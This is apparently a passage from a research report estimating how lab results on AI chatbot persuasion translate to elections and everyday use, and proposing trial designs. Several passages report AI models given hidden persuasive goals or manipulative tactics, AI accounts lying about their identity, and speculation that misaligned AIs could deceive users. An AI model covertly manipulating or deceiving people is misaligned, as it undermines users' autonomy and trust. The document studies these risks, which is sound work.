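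The average can be low because few people raised the subject, even if the arguments were persuasive. If only one person in ten mentioned the policy, and those people moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average would be 0.034. The factor would then be close to one for anyone who mentioned the policy.

### Five factors from one example

Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points in the laboratory. A campaign texts 100,000 of a state's million voters, and 1 percent of those it texts talk to its chatbot. They take in half as much as a paid participant would, which halves the effect, and 40 percent of the reduced effect remains on election day.

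| Whose opinion, and when | Average change | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Paid participants, straight afterwards | 10 points | 1 |
| People who talk to the chatbot at home, straight afterwards | 5 points | 0.5 |
| The same people on election day | 2 points | 0.2 |
| Everyone the campaign texted, on election day | 0.02 points | 0.002 |
| All voters, on election day | 0.002 points | 0.0002 |

How much of a laboratory effect "survives in the real world" depends on which people are considered and on what date. Someone worried about a relative who argues with the chatbot should use the second or third row. The last row is the relevant one for the election result, and its factor is a thousand times smaller than the third row's.

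### Borrowing a factor from other research

Social scientists have compared controlled experiments with real settings for years, but their results don't supply a number that researchers can apply to AI.

Coppock and Green (2015) reviewed studies that had tested similar treatments in both the laboratory and the field. The rank correlation between laboratory and field results was 0.73, so treatments that had larger effects in one setting tended to have larger effects in the other. This supports using the laboratory to compare how persuasive two chatbots are. The correlation is little help in estimating the discount, because it would be perfect even if every effect were a hundred times smaller in the field. Coppock and Green also warned that researchers may have been selective in which pairs of laboratory and field results they chose or published.

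Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) ran laboratory and field versions of an experiment on news stories at the same time, with people from the same population. The effects were larger in the laboratory, presumably in part because people at home can skip a story.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared trials of "nudges", such as reminder letters, published in academic journals with trials that two organisations ran for American governments. The average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in the government trials, a ratio of 0.16. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Without that part, the journal average would be roughly 3.6 points and the ratio about 0.4. Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges.

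The factor of 0.16 would therefore discount the largest AI experiments too heavily. Their samples include tens of thousands of people, so luck and selective publication probably explain little of their average effects. The main reason to discount them is that participants had to talk to the AI.

In research on partisan news, by contrast, experiments have generally found smaller effects than studies of real audiences, as Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion*. Real viewers may watch a channel for years, which could give it more influence than a single article. They also choose the channel, which can make its influence look larger than it is. If repeated exposure does add up, the laboratory effect might need to be multiplied by a factor above one for regular AI users.

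### Building the estimate

A better approach is to estimate each step between the laboratory and the real setting:

average change = reach × take-up × attention × effect among choosers × persistence − displaced influence

*Reach* is the share of the population that could have the conversation, and *take-up* is the share of those people who start it. *Attention* is how much they take in compared with a paid participant. The *effect among choosers* is how far the conversation would move them if they were as attentive as a paid participant. *Persistence* is the share of the change that remains on the date that matters.

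*Displaced influence* is the change that would have happened anyway, averaged over the same population. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about rent controls instead of reading a newspaper article. If the chatbot moves her 3 points and the article would have moved her 2 points in the same direction, the chatbot's net effect is 1 point. If the article would have moved her 2 points in the opposite direction, the net effect is 5 points.

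Each term should describe the people who got through the previous step, because multiplying whole-population averages leaves out the covariance between exposure and effect.

### How long persuasion lasts, and whether it adds up

There is fairly good evidence on how long the effect of a single conversation lasts. In the experiments on politics by Hackenburg, Chen, Lin and their colleagues, between a third and just over half of the effect remained after four to six weeks. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, also found that an AI's effect lasted a month. The conversations had reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points in the first of two experiments on the Ukraine war and immigration.

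The effects of much briefer messages can also last. Baum and colleagues showed people a short video for or against breaking up large technology companies, then asked how many of nine companies they would break up. The MSNBC video raised the number by 0.49 compared with a cooking video, and 47 percent of that increase remained a week later. For the Fox News video, 37 percent of the effect remained, but that remainder could have been due to chance. Only 54 percent of participants returned for the second survey.

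Nobody knows how much a second or tenth exposure adds. Baum and colleagues tested this by giving some people an article on marijuana legalisation in each of two consecutive weeks. No combination of articles had more than 148 people, so the estimate was too imprecise to be of much use. Two Fox articles could have had anywhere from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. Baum and colleagues concluded that an adequate experiment on partisan news would need an unrealistically large number of people.

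The effect of repeated exposure should be easier to measure for AI conversations than for articles. Baum and colleagues calculated that their experiment would have been large enough to detect a doubling if a single article had been twice as persuasive. The Fox article moved opinion by 0.14 standard deviations, and Kalla's open conversation moved it by 0.36, more than twice as much. An experiment of similar size could therefore test whether two AI conversations persuade twice as much as one, although detecting a smaller gain would take many more people.

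Repetition can also backfire. In a study described by the Harvard Chan School, researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who viewed scientific authority favourably found the messages easier to read and became more likely to support action. Those who viewed it unfavourably found the messages exhausting and became less likely to support action. If AI conversations work the same way, daily exposure could make the views of two groups of users diverge while the average view barely changes.

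### A campaign bot that nobody asked for

In the first worked case, a campaign texts voters about a month before an election. The outcome is support for the campaign's candidate on a scale from 0 to 100. Each value in the table is *measured* in a similar setting, *borrowed* from a different one, or *assumed*.

| Term | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: voters texted | 10% | 50% | Assumed |
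| Take-up: people who type at least one message | 0.4% | 5% | Low: measured for an unpaid advertisement. High: borrowed from a vendor's claim |
| Attention | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed |
| Effect among choosers | 1 point | 5 points | Borrowed from paid participants |
| Persistence | 0.33 | 0.57 | Borrowed from paid participants |
| Displaced influence | Half the effect | None | Assumed |
| **Average change across all voters** | **0.00003 points** | **0.07 points** | |

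The effects come from the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, where each AI moved people by about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in Canada. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), a warning about ChatGPT's political bias made the chatbot 28 percent less persuasive. To account for suspicion of a bot that works for one side, the low value also applies this reduction to the US effect, which lowers it from 1.4 points to 1.

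In the election experiments, a one-point change on this scale was associated with a change of roughly one percentage point in voting intentions. At that rate, a campaign in a state with a million voters would gain between a third of one vote and about 700 votes.

The high estimate is about 2,000 times the low one. Take-up adds more to that range than any other term, since its high value is 12.5 times its low value. Reach and the effect among choosers each vary fivefold, and the other terms vary by a factor of two or less. Another persuasion experiment on paid participants would therefore do little to narrow the estimate. A campaign could measure take-up from its own records in an afternoon.

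### An assistant that people already use

The second case is a general-purpose assistant whose answers favour one candidate. It doesn't have to attract anyone, because people already ask it questions.

CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that between 8 and 40 percent of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey question. These figures already reflect both how many adults use chatbots and how many of those users seek election information, so multiplying them by the share of adults who use chatbots would discount for non-users twice.

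The slant of the answers is harder to estimate. For the post, 160 ChatGPT users asked it standard questions in the last days before the 2026 midterms, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). Memory shifted the slant by about a tenth of a point, mostly towards the user's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of the 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

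Chatbots are more likely to recommend a candidate to people who describe their politics in the conversation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study") reports on a Yale experiment with about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly. Thirty-six percent asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 percent of conversations and Claude in 40 percent. A recommendation based on someone's stated priorities may mostly confirm how they already leaned, but it could matter a good deal to someone who knows little about either candidate.

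The low estimate assumes that an answer rated 3 would move people by 1.4 points, as the American chatbots told to persuade did. If the effect is proportional to the slant, an answer rated 0.1 would move them by about 0.05 points. The high estimate assumes that the assistant argues as effectively as the Canadian chatbots. Both estimates assume that every assistant favours the same candidate.

| Term | Low | High | Basis |
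|---|---|---|---|
| Reach × take-up: adults who ask AI about the election | 8% | 40% | Measured in surveys |
| Attention | 0.3 | 1 | Low: borrowed from scrolling on search summaries. High: assumed |
| Effect among choosers | 0.05 points | 5 points | Low: borrowed, then scaled by an assumption. High: borrowed |
| Persistence | 0.33 | 1 | Low: borrowed. High: assumes that later answers renew the effect |
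| Displaced influence | Half the effect | None | Assumed |
| **Average change across all adults** | **0.0002 points** | **2 points** | |

Among a million voters, that is between 2 and 20,000 votes. The range is wide mostly because the effect among choosers varies a hundredfold, mainly with how slanted the answers are, while take-up varies only fivefold. The high estimate would hold only if every company built an assistant that campaigned for the same candidate, users read every word, and the effect did not fade. If only one assistant were slanted and it handled a third of election questions, both estimates would fall by two-thirds.

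### Counting the same loss twice

The formula can exaggerate the discount if one of its terms already includes another. Suppose a message would move people by 10 points if they read all of it, but people who choose it at home read half and move by 5. An experiment that measures these people at home will find the 5-point effect. Multiplying that by 0.5 for attention would give 2.5 points, half the actual effect.

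The same mistake is easy to make with other figures. An effect measured a month after a conversation already includes a month of fading. Experts told Chen and colleagues that 14 percent of a video's effect would remain, and that estimate already allows for inattention and one day of fading.

The effect of 0.034 standard deviations in Kalla's field experiment reflects how often the subject came up, how much of the chatbot's answers people read and how far those answers persuaded them. Because the comparison was with an unmodified chatbot, it also accounts for what an ordinary assistant would have told them. If participants' scores varied as much as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, this effect would be about 0.85 points out of 100.

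Estimating the effect on the whole population requires only one more number, the share of people who use chatbots. Asharq Al-Awsat cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 42 percent of American adults said they used chatbots to look for information. If every chatbot secretly argued for the same side of an economic policy, the average change across all adults would be about 0.42 × 0.85, or 0.4 points. This estimate is more trustworthy than the product of five uncertain terms, but it covers only one kind of policy and a period of eight weeks.

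### Is attention the bottleneck?

The two cases help explain why informed people disagree about how dangerous AI persuasion is. Simon expects several bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion, whether harmful or beneficial. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. In their 2025 study of opinions, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had also named competition for people's attention as a possible obstacle.

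The December 2025 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that differences in total impact usually depend more on how many people see a message than on how persuasive it is. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The campaign bot fits this argument well, since reach and take-up together vary about 60-fold, while the effect among people who choose to use it varies only fivefold.

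The essay's argument applies less well to an AI assistant. The owner of a product that already has an enormous audience can't increase its reach a hundredfold, but could make its answers a hundred times more slanted. The argument is about which content has the most impact, and it doesn't imply that persuasiveness is unimportant once the audience exists.

Some people expect daily use to remove the barrier altogether. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) contrasts a chatbot with a car salesman, whose motive is obvious and whom a customer can walk away from. It imagines a nurse who has told her employer's AI about her debts and divorce and then asks it whether to accept extra shifts at reduced pay. She started the conversation, trusts the source, and may not realise that it is persuading her. The article also claims that personalised messages are 65 percent more persuasive,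 which is hard to reconcile with the small gains from personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues found in much larger experiments. But the employer's control of the advice would matter even if the advice were not personalised.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* extends the argument to future systems. It suggests that a lie from such an AI would look as helpful as everything else it had told the user, and that sources that seem independent might repeat the lie because they all relied on the same AI. On this view, an AI could talk most people into something slightly outlandish, such as distrusting a longtime adviser.

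Kalla's result is evidence against the strongest version of this view for current chatbots. People used a chatbot for eight weeks while it secretly tried to persuade them, yet their views hardly changed. But it tried only when the policy came up, and few people need advice about economic policy as urgently as the nurse needs advice about her shifts. We can also infer little from the experiment about an AI that can choose the subject, control other sources or plan over months.

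### The missing real-world effects

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, its effects should be visible by now. He says that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, about 90 percent of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

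He also points to campaign chatbots and to covert propaganda from Russia, China and Iran. In one chatbot campaign he cites, 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied. None of the five propaganda operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far propaganda spreads. Many had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

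Writing for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. The disagreement with the experiments is partly about definitions, because Linch counts getting attention and building relationships as persuasive abilities, and so treats low take-up as evidence of low ability. The formula treats take-up as a separate term, so an AI can be excellent at arguing with people even if it is poor at getting them to listen.

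Linch also says experiments might understate the danger because ethical rules restrict what researchers can let an AI do. A real manipulator can have the AI lie about who it is, as the AI accounts in the Reddit experiment did.

Tadepalli attributes the gap partly to the guaranteed attention in experiments. He adds that people willing to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The second explanation is less convincing, because participants usually sign up before they know the topic, and conspiracy theorists changed their minds in experiments about beliefs they had chosen themselves.

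### Could an election reveal the effect?

Tadepalli's test can detect only large effects. At the high values in the first worked case, a campaign bot raises its candidate's share of the vote by about 0.07 percentage points and changes the gap between two candidates by 0.14 points. The polling error was almost 30 times that change, so the polls would have looked no different if the bots had worked as well as the high estimate allows.

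The direction of the polling error isn't informative either. Polls can be wrong because respondents were unrepresentative or turnout was unexpected, and an error of four points towards the Republicans could hide a small gain from their advertisements. AI-generated advertisements are also a poor test of AI conversations, because they are still advertisements and using AI may only have made them cheaper to produce.

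A polling miss can reveal only persuasion that happens after the last polls. If a slanted assistant moved voters gradually over a year, the polls would record their new opinions and the election result would match the polls. Even a 2-point shift, the high estimate in the second case, might not produce any polling error, though it would change the gap between two candidates by 4 points.

A randomised trial would be much more sensitive. Suppose a campaign texts everyone in randomly selected voting precincts, and precinct results otherwise vary by 3 points after adjusting for the previous election. At the high values, the bot would raise its candidate's share in the texted precincts by 0.14 points. Detecting that would take about 7,000 precincts in each group, which is possible only in a very large campaign. At the low values, the trial would need more precincts than exist.

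The failed propaganda operations are better evidence, because OpenAI could see directly that hardly anyone engaged with them. They suggest that cheap AI text doesn't attract an audience by itself. But these are only the operations OpenAI caught, and undetected ones might have done better. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* warns that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not become known until 2027 or later, much as the Trump campaign's use of Cambridge Analytica in 2016 became known only afterward.

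Tadepalli is right to reject the idea that AI campaigning moved the typical voter by anything like ten points, since a late swing that large would have been obvious. But the evidence does not justify his flat "no" to the question of whether laboratory persuasion carries over. The lack of a visible swing is consistent with AI persuasion having no effect, but also with it having won a few hundred votes in each of several close races.

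## How could benchmarks and trials include voluntary exposure?

Researchers can't detect small effects from election results, so they will have to design tests of how AI persuades people who are free to ignore it. AI companies and research institutes already test how persuasive models are, sometimes before release, but few of those tests record whether people would have chosen to start or continue the conversation.

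### What people can do in current tests

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 paid participants. A computer assigned each person one of two issues, the minimum wage or college fees for undocumented immigrants, and the chatbot argued for one side. In the second experiment, it always argued against what the person believed. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 16.7 percentage points and Grok 4 by 10.7.

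The first experiment came closer to voluntary exposure than most. Participants had to stay on the chat page for 30 seconds, and the survey moved them on after 500 seconds. Between those limits, they could go to the opinion questions whenever they liked, apparently without losing their payment. The typical conversation still lasted seven turns. Between 1.4 and 2.0 percent of people assigned to a chatbot gave no final answer, compared with 0.25 percent of the control group. Technical faults may explain part of that gap, but some people may also have given up their payment to leave the chat.

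Google DeepMind gave participants less freedom when it tested whether Gemini 3 Pro can manipulate people, meaning influence them by bypassing their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Most discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model for at least five turns, while a control group read one-sided information cards. Some versions of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as stirring up fear or guilt, while others had a hidden goal but no such instructions. In the policy conversations, the model used these tactics in 30.3 percent of replies with the instructions and 8.8 percent without them, but the instructions often made no detectable difference to what participants believed or did.

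Participants in the policy study couldn't choose the policy. The researchers also barred them from leaving the browser window, because the organisations they could donate to were fictional and a quick search would have revealed this. At home, people can check a claim in another tab, so this rule removed a defence they would normally have. Participants in the health study did choose between sleep, digestion and inflammation, but since everyone chose, the results can't show what difference choosing made.

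Other tests have no human listener. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to persuade a second model, which played a user, on 600 topics. A third model judged whether they tried. The test measures willingness to persuade, not success. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried in about 30 percent of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. Nobody should test recruitment to a terrorist group on real people, and whether a simulated user can leave hardly matters when the test only measures what the model will attempt.

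The option to leave a conversation matters more when researchers measure whether the simulated person changes its answer. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which AI models discussed nine topics, such as nuclear energy and self-driving cars, with 8,913 people and then with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that played the voter. A 2026 update covers ten newer models but includes no new human trial. These models shifted the simulated voter's attitude in 82 to 99 percent of conversations. The scores are so close to the maximum that researchers can hardly use them to distinguish one model from another.

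| Test | Listener | Refusing the conversation | Changing the subject | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of seven models | Paid participants | Only by quitting the study | They can type anything, but the chatbot has a side to argue | After 30 seconds, in the first experiment |
| Google DeepMind's test of manipulation | Paid participants | Only by quitting the study | As above, with a choice of three topics in the health study | After five turns |
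| Shanghai test with people | Recruited participants | Only by quitting the study | They can type anything, but the chatbot has a side to argue | After more than five turns |
| Shanghai test with a simulated voter | An AI model | No | Fixed topic | No |
| FAR.AI's test of willingness to persuade | An AI model | No | Fixed topic | No exit described |

### Adding choice to a paid experiment

The smallest change would be to add an arm in which participants choose whether to use the chatbot, which would estimate the effect among those who do. This is easy to program, but if 30 percent of the group chooses the chatbot, the experiment needs about 11 times as many people to be as precise as one with forced exposure. A choice arm also captures only the decision to start a conversation, but people decide after every reply whether to continue.

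An exit button would record whether participants choose to continue after they start talking to the chatbot. They could stop at any point, keep their full fee and go straight to the final questions. The researchers would have to include everyone who left in the analysis. The difference between the chatbot group and a control group would then be the effect of a chatbot that people can stop using when they want.

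The weakness is that participants on a fixed fee have a reason to leave early. If the researchers instead make those who leave wait out the ten minutes in front of a blank page, participants will keep talking even to a dull chatbot.

Offering other activities would let participants skip the chat without finishing the session sooner. Everyone could spend ten minutes on a page with the chat, news articles, short videos and a puzzle, and switch between them freely. But the result would depend on how attractive the alternatives are, as Srinivasan's work on adverts suggests. Researchers could randomly vary the alternatives, though each extra set would need another group of participants.

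An exit button also makes it harder to measure the effect of a longer conversation. People who stay for eight turns will probably have changed their minds more than people who leave after two, but they may have stayed because they already found the chatbot convincing. Researchers could measure the effect of the extra turns by ending some conversations at a randomly chosen point.

Participants could choose the topic as well. They might type any question they like, and a model would turn it into a statement for them to rate before and after the conversation, much as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories. A computer would randomly assign the chatbot a side. This would show how far people move on their own questions. However, if participants raised politics as rarely as Claude's American users do, 10,000 of them would produce about 50 political conversations.

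A menu of ten policies would be more practical. Everyone would rank the policies by how much they wanted to discuss them, and a computer would give half the participants their first choice and the rest a random policy. Among people who discussed rent controls, researchers could compare those who had ranked the subject first with those who hadn't, using a control group for each. Lin and colleagues couldn't make this comparison in their election experiments.

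### Taking the test outside the survey

All these changes still rely on people who signed up for paid work. Researchers can measure take-up among other people by recruiting without pay, for example through advertisements. Each conversation costs little this way, but the effect on opinion is hard to measure. Someone who ignores an advertisement for a chatbot is unlikely to answer a survey about it, and someone who leaves after one reply probably won't stay for the final questions.

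A company that runs an assistant could avoid some of this by randomising an offer inside its product. It could show some users a button that says "Compare the arguments on this ballot measure" and later survey a random sample of all users, including those who never saw the button. This would estimate the per-invited effect in ordinary use. The trial would cost the company little because it already has the audience, but detecting a small effect would take a huge number of survey answers. Outside researchers would need the company's permission, and the company could withhold an embarrassing result unless it had publicly registered the trial beforehand.

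Chat logs could record what happens between the offer and the survey. Volunteers would let researchers read their conversations and would answer questions about their opinions every few weeks. The logs would show what people ask, how often politics comes up and when they stop. They can't show by themselves that a chatbot changed anyone's mind.

Random assignment would deal with that, as it did when Kalla gave people different chatbots for eight weeks. By linking the logs to the surveys in such a trial, researchers could also tell whether a small average effect came from weak arguments or from people seldom raising the subject. The main drawbacks are loss of privacy and a narrower sample. Some people will refuse to share their data, as many of DebunkBot's users did, and those who agree may avoid asking embarrassing questions while researchers are watching.

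### Simulated users

Running thousands of conversations with people for every new model is slow and expensive. Simulated users are an attractive alternative, but so far they have been too easy to persuade.

In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tested messages about climate change on three groups of about 1,200: real Americans, AI models playing those same Americans, and AI models playing invented people. Some read a fixed statement and others had a five-round chat. The real Americans' belief in climate change, measured on a 0-to-100 scale, barely changed. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the simulated Americans ended 7.5 points higher than the real ones, and the invented people ended 11.1 points higher.

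A simulation that ranks persuasion strategies wrongly is harder to correct than one that consistently exaggerates their effects. If simulated users always moved three times as far as real ones, researchers could divide by three. Doudkin and colleagues compared four strategies, and the simulated participants' average beliefs after each one correlated at −0.89 with those of real participants. With only four strategies, this could easily be chance. But the researchers had used 15,000 simulated participants to help choose those four from a list of seven, so they may have dropped a strategy that works on humans without testing it on them.

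Shanghai AI Lab found the same inflation. The models it tested persuaded 76 percent of simulated voters and 51 percent of people. GPT-4o ranked second of ten models with simulated voters, at 89.5 percent, but eighth of nine with people, at 43.5 percent. Across the nine models in both tests, the correlation between the two rankings works out at about 0.5. Tests on simulated voters therefore give some indication of which models persuade people, but they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

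A simulated listener can also change the persuader's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

None of this shows when a real user would have left. Researchers could build leaving into a simulator as a set of probabilities, rather than relying on a language model to act bored. The simulator would draw each topic from the questions people ask in daily life, so most conversations wouldn't be about politics. After each reply, it would use the probabilities to determine at random whether the user leaves. It would also show the simulated user only part of each reply, perhaps the first 100 words of 300, to imitate limited reading.

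If *h*₁ is the chance of leaving after the first reply, *h*₂ the chance of leaving after the second, and so on, then

chance of seeing the fifth reply = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × (1 − *h*₃) × (1 − *h*₄)

If users have a 30 percent chance of leaving after each reply, 24 percent (0.7⁴) will see the fifth. A chatbot that saves its best argument for the fifth reply would do well in a fixed ten-turn test, but about three-quarters of these users would never see that argument.

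Researchers can estimate the chances of leaving from logs. If 1,000 conversations reach a second reply and 300 end there, *h*₂ is 0.3. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, could also let the chance depend on the reply:

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a* + *b* × number of words + *c* × disagreement

Here, disagreement is 1 if the reply contradicts the user and 0 if it doesn't. The method finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the logs. A positive *c* would mean people are more likely to leave when the chatbot contradicts them.

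Logs, however, don't show whether a user ended a conversation because she was annoyed or because she had her answer. They also don't record how much she read, which takes eye-tracking or scrolling data to measure. Ordinary assistants seldom try to persuade anyone, so estimates of how likely people are to leave a persuasive chatbot should come from experiments with an exit button. Estimates of how much opinions change should also come from human trials.

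Researchers can use a simulator to decide which models to test on people, by checking whether one model stays ahead of another when 10, 30 or 50 percent of simulated users leave after each reply. The simulator can't show how many people really leave, because the researchers set that figure themselves. Before using it to choose models, they should check that it can predict the result of a human trial they didn't use to build it.

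### A workable trial

A single trial could measure both forced and voluntary exposure with about 9,150 members of a survey panel. The researchers pay them for two short surveys. The first covers ten policies, so that participants can't easily guess which one the trial is about. A few days later, a computer randomly assigns each person one of three chatbots. Model A and model B have instructions to argue for rent controls, and the third is an ordinary assistant with no instructions to take a side.

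For each chatbot, 2,750 people receive a message saying they can ask an AI about rent controls if they like, but won't be paid for it. Another 300 must complete at least five turns to earn an extra fee. Two days later, everyone receives the second survey, whether or not they opened the chat. The main outcome is support for rent controls on a 0-to-100 scale. Researchers could also include a link to a real petition or a reading list to test whether people act on their opinions.

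The invitations are identical and the user always types first, so people decide whether to start before they can tell which chatbot they have. Those who start with model A should therefore be similar to those who start with the ordinary assistant, and the difference between their average final ratings estimates the effect among people who choose to start. The comparison includes everyone who starts, even people who leave after one reply.

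Suppose 10 percent of those invited start and 80 percent of people answer the second survey. That gives 220 starters per chatbot. If ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for the first survey, the estimated effect among starters has a margin of error of 2.8 points, and the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 4 points. An encouragement design, which compares everyone invited and divides by take-up, would have a margin of 8.9 points because it doesn't identify who would have started in every group.

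Paying participants £12 an hour would cost less than £20,000 in total, before the panel's fees, if each survey took five minutes and each required conversation took ten. The main uncertainty is take-up. If it were only 1.2 percent, as with the $1 offer that Chen and Kalla's team made on Meta, the trial would need about 23,000 invitations per chatbot. A pilot with 500 invitations would show early on whether take-up was that low, since 10 percent take-up would produce about 50 conversations and 1.2 percent about six.

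The published report should define what counts as starting a conversation (here, typing one message) and include the wording of the invitation and what people received for accepting. For each model, it should give the share of invited people who started, the number of turns they completed, the average effect among those who started and the average effect across everyone invited. These results should appear next to the average effect per participant in the required conversations. The report should also include how many people started a conversation but skipped the second survey, because people annoyed by a pushy chatbot may be the least likely to return.

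The table shows why one number isn't enough. All the figures are invented, and the effects are relative to the ordinary assistant.

| Invented result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-participant effect (required conversation) | 12 points | 9 points |
| Take-up | 10% | 10% |
| Starters who complete five turns | 30% | 70% |
| Effect among choosers | 5.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Per-invited effect | 0.50 points | 0.69 points |

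The example assumes that starters who complete five turns move as far as participants who were required to stay, and that those who leave earlier move by 2 points. Model A's average effect among starters is then 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.0, and model B's is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9. Model A is more persuasive than model B when people have to stay but less persuasive when they can leave. It would overtake model B if about half of its starters completed all five turns.

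A trial of this size couldn't reliably distinguish 5.0 from 6.9, which would take about 980 starters, or more than 12,000 invitations, per model. Existing data provide only weak evidence that such reversals might happen. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model, but its typical conversation lasted five turns, compared with seven for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Claude wrote about as many words in total as Grok, so its conversations may have had fewer turns simply because its longer replies used up the time.

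### Consent

Telling people that a chatbot will try to persuade them may change whether they start a conversation and how they respond, but not telling them means trying to change their minds without their agreement. As a reasonable compromise in the trial above, researchers could explain at the first survey that the study includes optional conversations with AI systems, that some of these systems argue for one side, and that they will reveal which ones afterwards. They could also tell a random subset of participants which chatbot they have, to measure how much the secrecy affects the results.

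Google DeepMind's researchers used more deception than that. They told participants in the finance and health studies that they were trying out new AI platforms, and they invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations seeking donations. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Every session ended with a video and written explanation, followed by a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood it.

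That safeguard works only if people stay to the end. Someone who clicks on an advertisement, reads two replies and closes the page may leave with a false belief, and the researchers can't correct it if they don't know who that person is. A test that lets people leave whenever they want therefore needs consent beforehand and a way to reach everyone afterwards. A survey panel provides both, while the secret experiment on Reddit began without users' consent.

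Tests inside a product are harder to justify. Users have accepted the company's terms of service, but few people would take that as permission to try to change their politics. A company could instead compare versions of its assistant that it would be willing to release anyway, none with a hidden goal, and measure whether one changes users' opinions more than another. It would learn, without secretly trying to persuade its customers, how much its ordinary answers influence them.

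Chat logs can also contain private information about people who haven't agreed to share it. A user who shares what she wrote about her divorce, for example, may reveal details about her husband without his consent. Researchers could reduce the intrusion by using software to extract only the topic, the number of turns and the position the chatbot took, then deleting the text.

Ethics also limits what researchers can learn from any trial. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't defend causing participants real harm, so participants in their study risked only small bonuses. No ethical trial can therefore show how many people a chatbot could talk into losing their savings.

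### Why keep forced exposure

A developer has to assess a model before release, when the model has no users whose choices the developer can observe. Google DeepMind included results from its manipulation tests in the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. Forced exposure suits pre-release testing because it is quick, needs few participants per model and gives every model the same opportunity to persuade participants.

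Take-up also depends on things other than the model, such as the invitation, the price and the app it appears in. A model that hardly anyone uses today could have millions of users next month if a phone maker adopts it. Its take-up figure would then be out of date, but the result from a forced-exposure trial would still show how much the model can persuade people once it has their attention.

Developers should describe a forced-exposure result as persuasiveness under required attention, not as a worst case. People who choose a conversation may respond more strongly than the average participant, and months of use may have a larger effect than ten minutes. Developers also shouldn't call a model safe just because its average effect across everyone invited is close to zero, since the researchers may have written a dull invitation that few people accepted.
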